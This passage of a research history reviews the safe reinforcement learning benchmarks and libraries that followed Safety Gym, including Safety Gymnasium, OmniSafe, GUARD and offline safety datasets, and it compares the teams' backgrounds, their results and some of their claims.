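A team at Peking University kept OpenAI's version of the problem and modernised the software. *Safety Gymnasium* gives mostly practical reasons for the change. Safety Gym depends on mujoco_py, which had been unsupported since 2021 and required particular compiler versions. Safety Gym's camera images showed only basic shapes and rendered slowly on servers without a display. The new suite uses MuJoCo directly and installs with one command. The team writes in a footnote that Safety Gym inspired its work.

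The suite keeps Safety Gym's robots, tasks and obstacles. New tasks include driving around a circle between walls and running under a speed limit. The team adjusted the Point and Car robots to stop them from shaking, so scores from the two suites may differ even on tasks with the same name.

The larger additions are realistic camera images and tasks for several agents. In one of these, two agents share the body of a robot ant, and each controls four of its eight joints. All the agents receive the same reward, but each has its own costs and limits:

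maximise J_r(π_1, …, π_n) subject to J_ci(π_1, …, π_n) ≤ d_i for every agent i

Each agent's cost depends on what the others do. If the agent controlling one pair of legs pushes harder, the other agent may break the speed limit without changing its own behaviour.

The team also released a library of 16 algorithms and tested them across 54 environments. On the six speed-limit tasks for single robots, PPO-Lagrangian had a 98% lower safety cost than ordinary PPO but earned 45% less reward. The navigation tasks, which resemble those in the original Safety Gym, were harder. The table shows how many of the 20 reported navigation results stayed within the limit.

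| Algorithm | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 14 |
| CUP | 11 |
| PPO with a PID multiplier | 9 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 8 |
| CPO | 8 |

Members of the same team developed CUP, so the team does not seem to have favoured its own work in the comparison. The count partly conflicts with their conclusion that the PID controller improved safety. They based that conclusion on costs throughout training. The PID version entered the most unsafe range less often during training, but it more often ended above the limit. Results also depend on whose code is used. When the team compared three versions of CPO on the Car robot's Button task, the final cost was 1.75 times the limit with its own code, 3.30 times with Gronauer's and 3.65 times with OpenAI's.

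The algorithms in the two suites barely overlap. Yuan and colleagues' 2021 paper includes two ordinary learning algorithms, a safety layer and two methods for resisting disturbances, but neither CPO nor a Lagrangian method. *Safety Gymnasium* reports results for 13 algorithms, all from reinforcement learning, of which the PID multiplier is the closest to a controller. Neither paper compares a predictive controller with PPO-Lagrangian, although both suites appeared after calls for such comparisons.

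### A library that kept old methods running

The same Beijing team had already replaced OpenAI's baseline code with *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023). The paper points out that OpenAI had not maintained its code since releasing it, and that the code needed TensorFlow 1, a long-superseded version of a machine learning library. *OmniSafe* lists 33 supported methods, including CPO, the PID method, LAMBDA and Sauté RL, so it brings together work by OpenAI, Krause's group in Zurich and Huawei.

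An "adapter" layer connects each method to the environment. Sauté RL, for example, needs the agent to see how much of its safety budget is left. A researcher can convert an ordinary constrained task to this form by swapping the adapter and changing little other code. The developers tested their implementations of the methods on Safety Gym and on speed-limit tasks.

Ji and colleagues also wrote tutorials and mathematical derivations for novices. This makes OmniSafe the clearest attempt among the successors to bring new people into constrained reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show who read the tutorials.

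### From several agents to constraints to alignment

Yaodong Yang, the senior author of both Beijing projects, came from multi-agent learning. In 2018 he co-wrote a well-known paper on training very large groups of agents, which was not about safety. By the definitions used here, he is a switcher. He had begun working on safety by 2021, when he and colleagues published MACPO, a constrained method for several agents. They tested it on multi-agent versions of other robot tasks, so Safety Gym's own tasks do not seem to have drawn him to safety research. His background helps explain why *Safety Gymnasium* has tasks for several agents.

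The team's 2022 method, CUP, was for a single agent. OmniSafe followed in May 2023, and its code was already hosted under the name PKU-Alignment. Ji and colleagues write in the abstract that the philosophy of safe reinforcement learning is to "align RL agents with harmless intentions and safe behavioral patterns". Later that year members of the team released Safe RLHF and BeaverTails, a dataset of human judgments about chatbot answers. They also wrote a long survey of AI alignment with co-authors including Brian Tse and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation.

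Eight of OmniSafe's ten authors also co-wrote BeaverTails, Safe RLHF or the alignment survey, which is good evidence that people from constrained reinforcement learning took up alignment. Yang, Ji and Dai clearly worked on constrained reinforcement learning first, since all three had worked on CUP. The other five may have started on both subjects at about the same time, as students in a laboratory that was already shifting towards alignment.

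The team could reuse a method from constrained learning in Safe RLHF, which needed a separate cost and a Lagrange multiplier. But ChatGPT came out in November 2022, between CUP and OmniSafe, and many machine learning researchers turned to language models as a result, whatever they had worked on before. The team might have taken up alignment even without experience of constraints, though it would probably have used a different method.

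The team's wording is weaker evidence of its motives than its choice of projects. *Safety Gymnasium*, from the same year as OmniSafe, mentions safer and more reliable applications in its abstract but not alignment. Nine of the paper's ten authors had also worked on OmniSafe, so the two abstracts differ more than the teams do. After taking up language models, the team still worked on robots, including household robots.

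### Control researchers who kept OpenAI's design

Changliu Liu's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University was already working on safe control before Safety Gym came out, and used the benchmark for its safe set algorithm. The laboratory's own suite, *GUARD*, builds on code from Safety Gym, Achiam's *Spinning Up* course and SafeRL-Kit, a toolkit by Linrui Zhang and colleagues, who had probably been new to safety. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published *GUARD* in 2024, a year after the preprint.

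The team wanted more kinds of robots and hazards, so it added eight robots, including a drone and two arms. In the new Chase task the robot follows moving targets, and in Defense it keeps them out of a protected area. Some hazards float in the air. Others, called ghosts, move slowly towards the robot, so it cannot stay safe by standing still.

*GUARD* criticises rival suites for their narrow choice of robots and tasks, but some of its criticism is inaccurate. It says safe-control-gym supports only navigation, although that suite's tasks are balancing and following a path. It also faults Safety Gymnasium for limited support of modern algorithms, although Safety Gymnasium has 16 algorithms to *GUARD*'s eight.

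Surprisingly, given the laboratory's history, *GUARD* includes only model-free methods, on the grounds that they rely on fewer assumptions, and omits the laboratory's own safe set algorithm. The suite defines safety as machine learning researchers do, as a limit on expected cost, but the team set the limit to zero. CPO, its variant PCPO and the Lagrangian methods all failed to reach zero violations reliably. Methods that correct the agent's actions worked on simple robots but often failed on complicated ones such as the ant, whose costs are harder to predict.

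The team divides each algorithm's cost by the cost of TRPO, which ignores safety, and reports that most safe algorithms held up well when ghosts replaced stationary hazards. That conclusion depends on the scaling. If TRPO's cost rose from 10 to 40 and a safe algorithm's cost rose from 5 to 12, the scaled cost would fall from 0.5 to 0.3, even though the safe algorithm's actual cost had more than doubled. The result shows that the safe algorithms did better relative to TRPO, which is a weaker claim than saying they held up well.

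### Learning from recorded data

Another Carnegie Mellon group, led by Ding Zhao, tried to avoid dangerous exploration by training the agent on a fixed set of recordings instead of letting it explore, an approach called offline learning. Zhao had earlier worked on testing the safety of self-driving vehicles, and his group published a constrained learning method in 2020. In *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024), the group and researchers at Google DeepMind argue that nobody can let an untrained car try unknown actions on real roads.

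The collection has more than 75,000 recorded runs from 38 tasks: 21 from Safety Gymnasium, eight from Bullet-Safety-Gym and nine from a driving simulator called MetaDrive. The group made the recordings by training agents in simulation under several cost limits, with methods that included CPO and the PID multiplier. It then removed runs that were too similar. The agents that produced the data learned by trial and error, but anyone who uses the data can skip that stage.

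A simple method was the safest on tasks like those in Safety Gym. It discards every run that exceeded the cost limit and trains a network to imitate the rest. It stayed within the limit on 13 of the 16 navigation tasks with the Point and Car robots. The Constrained Decision Transformer, which predicts actions from past events and a target for reward and cost, stayed within it on only four but usually earned more reward. Liu and colleagues averaged these results over three cost limits and three random seeds.

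Other algorithms estimate the long-run cost of each action, and small errors in the estimate can make them exceed the limit or act so cautiously that they achieve little. The group tuned all the algorithms by running them in the simulator. This shows the best they can achieve, but an engineer with only recordings from a real vehicle could not tune them this way.

The recordings can also mislead agents if they leave out the safe runs with the highest rewards. When the group removed those runs, risky behaviour looked like the only way to earn high rewards, and agents trained on the Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks became less safe. A company's driving records could have the same gap if its careful drivers were also its slowest.

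### The builders compared

| Project | Team | Senior author's earlier field | Reason for building it | Kept from Safety Gym | Main change | Baseline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullet-Safety-Gym, 2022 | Munich | No senior author | Proprietary simulator, scattered tests | Goal task, cost limit | Safety judged after training | TRPO-Lagrangian first in 10 of 16 |
| safe-control-gym, 2022 | Toronto | Learning-based control | No shared test for controllers and learning agents | Gym interface, limits on the robot's state | Equations and disturbances | Controller needed a tenth of the data or less |
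| GUARD, 2023 | Carnegie Mellon | Safe control | Too few robots and dangers | Code, cost signal | Drones, arms, chasing hazards | Zero violations hard to reach |
| OmniSafe, 2023 | Peking University | Multi-agent learning | Outdated baseline code | OpenAI's baseline methods | 33 methods in one library | PPO beat two other libraries on 4 of 6 tasks |
| Safety Gymnasium, 2023 | Peking University | Multi-agent learning | Unsupported software | Robots, tasks, costs | Vision, several agents | PPO-Lagrangian within the limit on 14 of 20 |
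| Offline datasets, 2024 | Carnegie Mellon, Google DeepMind | Self-driving vehicle safety | Exploration too dangerous | Tasks, through Safety Gymnasium | Recorded data only | Imitating safe runs was safest |

Four of the five teams had a senior author, and three of those four came from control or vehicle safety. The fourth, Yang, had switched to safety from another field, and his team built two of the six projects, including the one that most directly replaced Safety Gym. Counting by project therefore makes newcomers look more important than counting by team. Neither count gives a reliable share, because there are only five teams and two of them work at the same university.

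### New fields since 2025

SafeOR-Gym, released in 2025, extended this line of benchmarks to operations research, the study of how to plan and schedule with limited resources. Can Li's group at Purdue University, which works on optimisation in chemical engineering, built it with nine planning and control problems from areas such as energy, manufacturing and supply chains. It connects to OmniSafe, so users can run existing constrained algorithms on these problems instead of on simulated robots. The group already had experience with constraints, which are central to its field, but most earlier suites had offered it little of practical interest.

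Tristan Tomilin, CRAX's first author, came from another part of machine learning and had no earlier record in safety research. In 2023 he published a benchmark, built from scenes in the video game *Doom*, for continual learning, in which an agent has to learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. He then used the same game for a safety benchmark, released in 2025, before turning to faster robot simulations.
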